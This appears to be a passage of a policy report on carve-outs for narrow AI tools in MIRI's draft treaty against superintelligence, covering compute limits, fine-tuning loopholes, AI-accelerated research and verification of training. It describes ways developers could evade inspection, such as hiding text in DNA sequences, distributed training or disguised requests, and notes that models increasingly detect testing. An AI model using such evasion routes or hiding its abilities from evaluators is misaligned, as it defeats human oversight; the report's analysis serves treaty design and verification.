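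The treaty could instead provide that "AI systems that exchange results automatically count as one system, which needs its own declared task, and the compute used to train its parts is added together." The drug laboratory would need a new permission, but it could get one. Unless the rule ignored small components, it would inconvenience hospitals, which connect scan readers to scheduling and record-keeping software. It would also ban almost any research tool that uses an older chatbot to understand questions, because the compute used to train the chatbot would put the total over the ceiling. Drafters would probably have to exclude older models from the sum, and the main danger would then come from those models.

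One programmer can write a coordinating program in an afternoon, so inspectors would often miss a new combination. Missing one matters less if none of the parts can plan or understand language, because a short program is unlikely to supply either ability.

### Further training of an approved model

An approved model can become a different model with more training. How far it can change depends heavily on what it learned first. OpenAI researchers measured this in 2021 by training models on English text and then on Python, a programming language. With only 300,000 characters of Python, a model of 40 million weights did about as well as one that had never seen English but had roughly 1,000 times as much Python. For small amounts of Python, the value of the earlier training followed a simple rule:

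D_T ∝ D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_T is the amount of extra Python that the English training was worth, D_F is the amount of Python the model received, and N is its number of weights. Making the model ten times as large multiplies the benefit of the English training by about 2.4, while giving it ten times as much Python multiplies the benefit by only 1.5. A large general model can therefore learn a new speciality from very little data.

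Further training can also make a general model much stronger. DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model and rewarded it for solving problems with checkable answers. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. According to the company, this took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million used to train V3. If the chips ran equally efficiently in both cases, the extra training came to roughly 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft sets its limit on further training at 10^23 FLOP, so it would barely have restricted this improvement.

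Turning a narrow model into a general one is much harder. A protein model has learned an alphabet of about twenty amino acids and no words. Some skill carries over between very different kinds of data. Stanford researchers found in 2020 that networks trained on music or Java code were better at predicting Spanish than networks trained on random symbols, but training on another human language helped far more. Anyone who wanted a chatbot would gain little by starting from AlphaFold, so this loophole is serious mainly for permitted tools built on a general model.

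The draft sets its limits for a single training run and does not specify whether later runs on the same model count toward the total. A better clause would be, "The training compute of a model includes all compute used to train it and every model from which it descends. Training an exempt model for another task requires a new permission, whatever the amount of compute." For models older than the treaty, the count would have to start when the treaty took effect, or most of them would already be over the limit.

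Without an allowance for further training, this clause would wrongly stop a hospital from adapting a tumour detector to its new scanner. The treaty could permit up to 10^21 FLOP of further training on the same kind of data for the same task. For the small version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion weights, that would be enough to train on about 24 billion DNA letters, as many as in eight human genomes. Most laboratories could do their ordinary work within that limit.

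Whether anyone would notice a conversion depends on who holds the weights. In a monitored data centre, inspectors could compare the model with the approved version. If the weights are public, anyone with a few chips can retrain the model without being noticed. The treaty could forbid releasing exempt models' weights, but that would make it harder for scientists to build on each other's work. The Evo 2 team released its model's weights, and other researchers have been able to build on them without asking permission.

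### Narrow tools that speed up AI

A system can pass every test of narrowness and still help build general AI. In 2022 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which plays a single-player game. Each move is a step in a procedure for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor can't read, write or plan anything outside the game. But neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and AlphaTensor found procedures that ran 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual ones on particular chips.

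Google has also used a specialised AI system to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips. Outside researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those of ordinary design software. If the system works as well as Google believes, a tool that only places components has made general models cheaper to train.

MIRI's draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, so it covers this use of the layout tool. Using the same software to design phone chips would be lawful. AlphaTensor is a harder case, because a saving of 10 or 20 per cent falls short of the dramatic reduction that the draft restricts. AlphaTensor's developers could also truthfully say that they study mathematics.

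The clause could deny the exemption to "any AI system whose task or main foreseeable use is to design or improve AI systems, AI chips or the software that runs them." This would clearly exclude programs that search for better training methods. But if officials read "foreseeable" broadly, they would also ban AlphaTensor and much of the research on fast computing. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which weather forecasters and aircraft designers also need to do.

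It might be better to permit such borderline tools and adjust the limits. If an approved tool cut the computation needed for training by 15 per cent, the technical body could lower the ceiling by 15 per cent. That would cancel the gain for AI developers while letting the weather forecasters keep theirs. This requires honest measurement and a ceiling that officials can lower, and MIRI's draft makes lowering it difficult.

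Governments would probably notice a new chip in time, because chips take many months to design and manufacture, and the draft would put inspectors in the factories. They would learn of a faster algorithm when somebody published it, but they might never learn of one that a company kept to itself.

Some narrow tools are dangerous without bringing ASI any closer. For a 2021 security conference, a small American drug company used its molecule-design model to search for toxic compounds instead of avoiding them. The model generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. An ASI treaty can leave this danger to weapons policy if it includes a sentence stating that an exemption does not permit anything that another treaty or national law forbids. That sentence would wrongly ban very little, but it wouldn't make such quick misuse any easier to notice.

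### Older general models

MIRI's draft would let people keep using the general models that exist when the agreement takes effect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. This let them focus on training, which is easier to monitor. They also wrote that if somebody had already trained an AI that could automate much of AI development, governments would also need to control inference, using more invasive measures.

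Evidence that this may have happened came fifteen months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

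The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent. Still, METR saw the redacted material and was prepared to publish the conclusion.

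If the estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose that progress in AI is the sum of two growth rates, a for better algorithms and c for more training compute. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, algorithms have to improve at a new rate of

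2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

This is three times the old rate if a and c were equal, and 2.5 times if c was half of a. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, making two to three times as much progress then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first, but calls the number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

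Scher and colleagues may still have been right in 2025, because they were judging the models of that August, and METR studied a company using newer ones, including some it had not released. But we can't assume their judgment will hold for a treaty that takes effect in 2027. The "older models" would then include the ones that are speeding up Anthropic's research now, and the draft has no cut-off date to exclude them.

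A treaty would make these models less useful for AI research, because it would also take away most of the computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a laboratory that lost 99.9 per cent of its experiment compute but kept a tenfold gain in labour would progress at a tenth of its former pace (√(10/1,000)). Without the AI, it would progress at about 3 per cent of that pace. Cotra didn't design the model for such extreme cuts, but the direction of the effect is probably right, and this is the best reason to think the gap would be tolerable.

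Other facts are more worrying. Many of the innovations in the study that Scher cites each took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop, which sixteen unmonitored H100s can do in 17 hours at full capacity. Scher also says that whether inspectors can verify a research ban depends partly on how few people can now advance the frontier. A government can keep in touch with a few thousand researchers, but an old model that can do part of their work can be copied any number of times.

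The problem will grow if governments wait. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to slow automated AI research. According to the letter, the companies are close to automating that research fully. If the signatories are right, a treaty with MIRI's current wording could leave fully automated AI researchers legal.

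Drafters have several ways to narrow this permission.

| Rule for older general models | Wrongly permits | Wrongly bans |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may run any model that exists when the treaty takes effect | Models that already speed up AI research | Almost nothing |
| Only models from before a fixed date, such as August 2025, may run | Old models with much better software around them | Newer models that hospitals and offices depend on |
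| Only models below a set score on AI research tests may run | Models that hide their ability | The best coding assistants |
| Any older model may run, but not for restricted research | AI research disguised as ordinary programming | Some teaching, statistics and safety research |

The draft already partly covers the last rule, since it forbids anyone to assist banned research by "providing controlled tools". But it doesn't define these tools, and a chatbot company would say it sells a general service. Even with a better definition, the rule would be hard to enforce on its own. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

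A combination of rules would be stronger. Models from before August 2025 could stay in use. A newer model could run only in monitored data centres, and only if it scored below a set level on tests of AI research. Nobody could use any model for restricted research. The clause might read, "No Party permits the operation of a general AI system completed after 31 August 2025 unless the technical body has found that it cannot substantially assist Restricted Research." This puts the burden of proof on the model's owner. It would be very disruptive, because skill at AI research is largely skill at programming and mathematics, and many companies would have to go back to models that are more than a year old. Models with public weights would remain a problem.

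The test scores would also need a good margin for error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

This gap would probably not become visible in time. The faster progress at Anthropic began around October 2025. METR had unusual access to the company's data, but published its estimate only in November 2026, thirteen months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public learned of that finding almost four months later. People who saw only public models had even less evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that one could argue from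 the public data alone that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

Governments therefore can't wait for a problem before they write the rule on older models. They would need to set the cut-off date in the treaty itself and require companies to declare their unreleased models before the treaty takes effect. Otherwise a company could finish its strongest research model the day before the cut-off and lawfully keep using it.

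## Checking that permitted work stays within its permission

A cut-off date for older models, like every other rule in the treaty, works only if inspectors can tell when a developer breaks it. They would find this much easier at some stages of a project than at others.

Suppose the hypothetical institute in Boston drops the research papers and program code from its plan but keeps all its biological data, 9.5 trillion tokens of DNA and brain-cell measurements. Training its 20-billion-weight model on this data takes about 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still over MIRI's ceiling. The Director-General grants an exemption for a model that handles only these kinds of data.

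### Declaration and approval

Before training, the institute gives inspectors its code, data and compute estimate. Inspectors can check the estimate against the numbers of weights and tokens, confirm that the code uses only whitelisted techniques, and scan every file with software. Ordinary English would stand out among DNA sequences, which use only four letters.

A determined cheat could write English in those four letters, using four of them for each character. Inspectors could look for this by comparing random samples with known genomes. In a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching someone who has falsified 0.1 per cent of the records, however many records there are. But 0.1 per cent of the institute's data is 9.5 billion tokens, roughly as much text as OpenAI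 used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Sampling therefore isn't enough to enforce a rule about the total amount of text, and software would have to search the whole dataset for hidden language.

Scher suggests that an AI could also review the code and report only what matters for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the AI had reviewed every version of the code and that nobody had tricked it.

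At this stage nobody can establish that the institute will run the code it has shown, or that it wants the model for the reason it gives. The plan may also change, since researchers often adjust a training run partway through. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance and require the institute to report any it makes.

### Supervised training

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations. But a few instruments can show roughly how much computing takes place. The institute's run should take about 27 days on 1,000 H100s at half capacity. If the electricity meter shows the chips under heavy load for 40 days, the institute has to explain what they were doing for the extra 13 or so.

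Compute leaves physical traces, which is why the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists it among the most promising things to verify. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that companies that rent out computing power probably already have the data to measure a customer's compute and to tell large-scale training from inference. But they mostly cannot check what code or data the customer used without seeing confidential material.

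A model's purpose leaves no such traces. If the institute trained a chatbot of the same size on 9.5 trillion tokens of English, it would need the same chips for the same 27 days and use about as much electricity, so the meter would show no difference between the chatbot and the genetics model. Purpose also depends partly on what people do with the model later, which no measurement during training can reveal.

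Inspectors can check whether the chips ran the declared code by rerunning part of the training. A developer normally saves checkpoints, copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training, and MIRI's draft lets the technical body ask for them. Inspectors could choose two successive checkpoints at random, train from the first using the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the second. Rerunning 1 per cent of the Boston project would take the same cluster about six and a half hours.

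A successful rerun shows that the institute did this part of the declared work, but the institute could still have done other work on the chips' spare capacity or in another building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the difficulty of verifying that something was not done as one of the main obstacles to any AI agreement. Distributed training, which spreads one run across many small linked clusters, weakens the scheme, and MIRI recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

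### Verification tools in 2026

Reruns are most useful if they match the original results exactly. Computer chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If reruns of honestly reported work never quite matched, a cheat could blame any discrepancy on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, demonstrated a way around this for inference. If the operator records the hardware, the software versions and a few other settings, a program running on an ordinary processor can reproduce the output of several kinds of Nvidia chip bit for bit. Cankaya tested this on a model with 4 billion weights, a fifth the size of the institute's. The demonstration did not cover training, and the program would need to be much faster for routine use.

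Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) demonstrates a tool that could monitor the institute's other chips. The tool uses readings such as power, temperature and memory use, without access to any code or data. It told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but did much worse on the best-disguised workloads. The method also depends on the owner being unable to tamper with the readings, and a government that owned the chips might well try.

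Other parts of MIRI's verification plan exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes a device that would sit on the cables leading into and out of a cluster and compute hashes of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code, computed from data, that changes if anyone alters the data. The institute would keep the data and inspectors would receive only the hashes. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the institute to produce the matching data. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

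Cankaya's working paper proposes combining such devices with a sealed room inside the data centre, where each side's own computers would check the samples and release only a verdict. Nobody has built this system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could find its mistakes. One unsolved problem is how to tell cheating from a fault. Cheats will claim faults too if inspectors excuse every mismatch that way, but treating every mismatch as a violation could destroy the treaty through false alarms.

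Some newer chips have secure enclaves, protected areas that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these still need research before a treaty could rely on them in AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect it will take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand a competent state, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check.

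Some of this testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes.

### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, the technical body can test the model. Like red-teaming, these tests can prove that the model has an ability but can't rule one out, because a failed attempt shows only that the methods the examiners tried didn't work.

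Researchers may find better ways to use a model after an examiner has tested it. In 2022 researchers in Tokyo and at Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent with no change to its weights. An examiner who had tested the model without those words would have seriously underestimated its ability.

Newer general models are also harder to test because they increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher writes that no existing evaluation method reliably copes with this. In March 2026, MIRI judged that AI's abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. A developer might also submit a weaker model than the one it trained. Inspectors can prevent that by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the final checkpoint, provided they can trust the machines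 that compute both.

The genetics model is easier to judge because inspectors have scanned its data and rerun parts of its training, and this evidence supports the test results. They could also train a copy of the model on a little English and compare it with a fresh network given the same training. If the copy learned much faster, it might have seen language before. This comparison could reveal earlier training on English spelled in DNA letters, but it could not prove that the model had no other hidden abilities.

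The draft does not require an exempt model to pass these tests before anyone uses it. Drafters should add that requirement and let the technical body retest the model whenever someone finds a better way to bring out hidden abilities.

### Later use and copying

The institute needed 1,000 chips for almost a month to train its model, but it can run the model on one. The model's 20 billion weights take up about 40 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If someone takes a copy out of the data centre, they can run it on unsupervised chips without inspectors knowing, and the institute may not notice that it was taken.

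Even on monitored chips, inference is harder to check than training. A training run is one long project with a plan that inspectors can read beforehand. A popular model may answer millions of requests a day, and harmless and forbidden requests put much the same load on the chips, so inspectors or their software would have to examine the content. Many AI companies already scan their users' requests for forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the forbidden uses they scan for, but much harder to prove to outsiders that the scanning covered everything. Users can also disguise a forbidden project, for instance by splitting it into innocent-looking questions.

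This matters a great deal for the older chatbots that people may still lawfully run, because they can help with AI research. The Boston model can't, whatever anyone asks it, so the main worry about a stolen copy is that someone will train it further. Restricting the connections between monitored chips is one way to prevent that. With current methods, large-scale training needs much faster links than inference, so a cluster with slow cables could run the model but could not easily retrain it.

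The institute could also keep the weights in a monitored data centre and let other biologists send in their sequences. Inspectors could then use a hash to check that the chips were running the approved version. That check has a clear answer, whereas deciding whether a particular use is permitted takes judgement, as Cankaya acknowledges. The arrangement depends on good security, and Scher doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state.

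### Checking what researchers do

An exempt project can also produce ideas that are useful outside it. An engineer at the institute might find a training method that could improve chatbots and try it out at home. Eight H100s were enough for many past innovations, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Using the idea at large scale is riskier for the engineer. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs a lot of chips. If the chips are monitored, reviewers may notice an unfamiliar method in the training code. A rule against using new methods in large runs is therefore easier to verify than a rule against discovering them.

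Inspectors have an easier job because few people can advance the frontier and most researchers obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Inspectors would lose much of this advantage if AI took over the research.

Verification also depends on how the treaty words its ban. If the treaty bans all new training, software can look for signs of training, but if it bans only experiments that improve general AI, someone has to understand what each experiment is for. An exemption makes this part of verification harder because it puts lawful and unlawful training on the same chips.

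Scher lists 28 methods that might help enforce a research ban, including whistleblowers and lie detectors. The table shows how some of them might work at the institute.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Contradictions between the declaration and what staff describe | People can lie, or be afraid to speak |
| Whistleblowers | Secret experiments or hidden chips | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
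| Resident auditors | Changes in daily work and staffing | They cannot follow work done elsewhere |
| Automated code review | New training methods in the institute's files | Researchers may keep the code on another computer |
| Statements signed by several employees | Disagreement about whether forbidden work is going on | Little use against a competent, determined cheat |
| Review before publication | Methods that might help general AI | Reviewers may misjudge how a method works at larger scale |
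| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Signs that someone has found a better method | Nobody can predict accurately how able a model should be |

The simplest methods are interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate as highly feasible within a year. In an interview, an engineer could check the institute's declaration against what they know of the project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest interviewing every employee for the same length of time, so that an employer can't tell who reported something.

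Rewards for whistleblowers would also help. A US programme for reporting financial misconduct gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which matters more to someone whose own government is cheating. Resident auditors have a precedent too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

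Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding them, while automated review works better in organisations that have declared their work. The Boston project has declared its work, so inspectors could probably check it fairly well. But they could learn nothing from its compliance about a laboratory that never applied for an exemption.

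### Medical data and trade secrets

The institute's data include people's genomes, and a patient cannot replace a genome that has leaked. The code may be worth a lot of money to a competitor. MIRI's draft lets the technical body's staff see both under supervision, with logs of who has looked at what. It forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but an inspector who understands a new method can still remember it.

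The draft also gives the technical body conflicting duties, since it must protect patients' data and trade secrets but pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Read literally, the second duty could cover American patients' genomes. US Justice Department rules have restricted Chinese access to bulk genetic data on Americans since April 2025, so many members of Congress would probably object. The treaty could solve most of the problem by requiring the body to keep raw training data at the institute and share only the findings.

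Cankaya's sealed room would protect secrets better because it releases only a verdict. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, could in principle replace the room, but such proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed one 2,048-token text, which the model itself can do in about a second. With both methods, inspectors would also have to rely on software to detect anything suspicious, so they might miss an unusual trick.

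### Surveillance of researchers

The draft would let officials interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in their laboratories. Scher's list adds monitoring software on work computers and secure offices without personal phones. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

An exemption could extend this surveillance to people who have nothing to do with ASI. The draft covers researchers in areas "adjacent" to restricted work, which could include every biologist who trains a large model. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. A narrow definition of "adjacent" would protect civil liberties better than a general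 promise to respect privacy.

The draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews. This could protect the researcher from foreign interrogators, but in an authoritarian country it could also silence the researcher.

Scher and colleagues reply that building ASI is the greater danger to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already watch people and inspect nuclear plants, and they propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is reasonable if ASI is close and a treaty could stop it, but it won't reassure someone who doubts either. It also doesn't justify powers that add little to verification.

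Some safeguards would barely hinder inspectors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests designing chip monitoring so that owners voluntarily supply evidence and regulators cannot control the chips remotely. MIRI's draft allows equipment that could disable chips remotely, but a project like Boston's hardly needs it because inspectors are on site. Governments could also pay displaced AI researchers to do other work, which is much less intrusive than monitoring their laptops. An international centre founded in 1994 did this for Soviet weapons scientists.

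### Free speech in the United States

A treaty cannot override the American Constitution, so the courts could strike down the draft's ban on publishing or teaching certain research. Its drafters point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

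The nuclear precedent covers a fairly small subject with few civilian readers. AI methods are harder to separate from ordinary science, and some judges have treated computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protected the source code of an encryption program, but the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place.

The government might do better to make review before publication a condition of the exemption. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. The Boston institute could sign a similar agreement in return for permission to exceed the ceiling. But a court might see the institute differently, because the officer had chosen to work with state secrets, while the institute would be giving up some of its freedom to publish in order to do its own research.

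The government would also have to persuade judges that the danger from ASI is serious and that the ban restricts no more speech than necessary. A clear exemption for work like the institute's would help with the second point, because it would leave most biologists free to publish.

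## Trying a sample clause on real research tools

Inspectors would apply an exemption to particular tools, so trying it on some is a good way to find its faults. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any draft treaty. It assumes that MIRI's limits apply to everything it does not exempt.

> 1. The technical body may permit an AI system that this treaty would otherwise prohibit or restrict, if the system has one declared task. The developer must list the system's inputs and outputs, and a score based on measurements from one field. The outputs may not include general text or program code.
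> 2. Training the system, every model it contains and every model it descends from must have taken no more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total.
> 3. Developers may use only training methods that the technical body has approved for the declared kinds of data.
> 4. Testers with full access to the weights must give the system a breadth test of 300 random tasks from outside its field. It may succeed at no more than three.
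> 5. Nobody may train the system for another task, or connect it to a system that would fail the breadth test, without a new permission.
> 6. The permission covers training the system, holding its weights and running it. It ends after two years unless the technical body renews it.

The compute ceiling allows a model the size of the large Evo 2, but it also allows a capable general model, so the clause relies mostly on the declared task and the breadth test to exclude general models.

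### Designing proteins

ESMFold2 is easy to judge. Biohub, an American research nonprofit, released it in May 2026 to predict the shapes of proteins and help design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and may block it. Biohub (2026) reports success rates of 36 to 88 per cent for small binders and 15 to 29 per cent for those based on antibodies, in laboratory tests against five targets that matter in cancer and immunology.

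The system takes in molecular sequences and returns coordinates, which biologists can compare with measured structures. It would fail all 300 outside tasks because it cannot read them. Biohub built it on ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion weights. Training ESMC took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *ESMC 6B*, Hugging Face's copy of the model's documentation. This is less than a quarter of MIRI's ceiling, so Biohub would need inspectors to approve the run but not an exemption from the ceiling.

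The most likely dispute is over Biohub's decision to give the models away. The clause lets laboratories hold the weights for only two years, but nobody could make thousands of them delete their copies. The clause therefore permits ESMFold2 only if Biohub keeps the weights to itself. That seems too strict, because a protein model is a poor starting point for a chatbot.

Protein design could help with augmentation mainly through gene editing in adult brains, which would require better editing enzymes and a solution to the separate problem of getting them into brain cells. Biohub says its atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences has revealed previously unknown evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes.

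### Predicting traits from genomes

A polygenic score predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Geneticists estimate a small effect for each of many DNA variants, then add up the effects of the variants a person carries. If they use a million variants from 500,000 people, one pass through the data takes about 10^12 operations. Even 10,000 passes would take a millionth of the compute that MIRI's draft lets anyone use without supervision, so the tool doesn't need the exemption, although it satisfies the clause.

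The embryo-screening company Herasight has one of the strongest polygenic scores for general cognitive ability. It explains 16.4 per cent of the variation in a test of fluid intelligence, according to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. Among unrelated people, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher goes with a test result 0.406 standard deviations higher. Some of that difference could come from upbringing, because parents who pass on favourable genes may also provide a favourable home. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect, and in 4,642 pairs the figure was still 0.355. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) estimates that that figure would be about 0.45 if the short tests measured ability without error.

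To work out what embryo selection could achieve, you need to know how much siblings differ in the score and how well the score predicts differences between them, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, and a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the expected gain is

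1.16 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 5.6 IQ points

With ten embryos the gain is about 7.4 points. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that any chosen embryo will lead to a birth and that the parents select for nothing else. The score also keeps only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans.

A gain of six or seven points in one generation would not produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, who would be a step or two beyond Einstein. Better scores would help, but geneticists need more data to produce them, rather than more compute. Explaining 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in educational attainment took a study of about three million people.

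Herasight has not published its algorithm, so outsiders can't check the 16.4 per cent figure. A larger dispute would be about eugenics, but a government that objected to embryo selection could not use the treaty to stop it, because the treaty requires no permission for software this small.

### Decoding brain signals

In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a speech decoder for a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of ALS. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. As he tries to talk, a small neural network estimates which sounds he intends. A simple language model turns the sounds into possible sentences, and OPT-6.7B, a general language model from Meta, helps choose between them. The decoder got about 97 per cent of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

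This device would not qualify for the exemption, because its output is ordinary English and testers could get OPT to do far more than three of the outside tasks. Denying the exemption would achieve nothing, since Meta published OPT's weights in 2022, so a thief would gain little by stealing a copy from a medical device. The team could probably continue without the exemption, because its own network is far too small to need supervision. But a team that wanted a decoder large enough to need supervision could not use the exemption.

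The most likely dispute is over how much of the sentence the language model writes. If the small network proposed every possible word each time, the language model could write any sentence. Testers could check for this by giving the decoder random noise or recordings of the man at rest. If it still produced sentences with high confidence, the words could not be coming from him.

The expiry date is a more serious mistake. The man would lose his voice after two years if the United States and China were arguing about something else at the time. People with Second Sight's retinal implants faced a similar problem when the company stopped supporting the devices around 2020.

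The decoder does not yet augment anyone, since the man spoke at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth the speed of ordinary conversation. But the same electrodes and decoding methods would be a starting point for anyone trying to connect a healthy brain to a computer.

### Mapping brains

Brain mapping is the hardest of the six cases. Some supporters of a halt hope that mapping will lead to brain emulation, but MIRI's drafters list brain mapping among the fields they may later want to restrict.

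To map brain tissue, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every cell from slice to slice. Google's flood-filling networks can do much of the tracing. Each network starts at a point inside a cell and works outward, adding the neighbouring parts of the image that it predicts belong to the same cell. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

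The tracing software easily satisfies the clause. It takes in images and outputs the shapes of cells, and researchers can score its output against tracing done by hand. It could also contribute a lot to augmentation, because tracing is one of the main obstacles to emulation. Even with software doing most of the tracing, people spent about 33 person-years correcting a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain, with its 86 billion or so neurons, would take about 20 million person-years, so nobody will make a human map without far better software.

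However, Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "keeps the door open" to restricting connectomics, the study of brain wiring, if it seems likely to lead to ASI. They list it as an AI paradigm alongside brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms, so they probably mean building AI from brain maps, not making the maps. But the draft does not make this distinction, and the Director-General could restrict the whole field immediately, at least for thirty days.

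There is good reason to worry about brain maps. Scher and colleagues observe that modern AI needs far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible, and human brains evidently use one. In 2024 researchers published an artificial network with the wiring of part of a fly's visual system. After they trained it to detect motion, its units behaved much like the fly's real cells. A motion detector is harmless, but if somebody worked out how the human cortex learns, an AI company could use the method without emulating anyone's brain.

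Wiring maps alone have so far revealed little that would help AI designers. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet simulated the whole animal faithfully, even though it has only 302 neurons. A map shows which cells are connected but not how the connections change as the animal learns. Emulation would require that knowledge, and AI designers would want it too. A treaty can permit mapping fairly safely, but it can't permit all the research that emulation requires without the results also helping AI.

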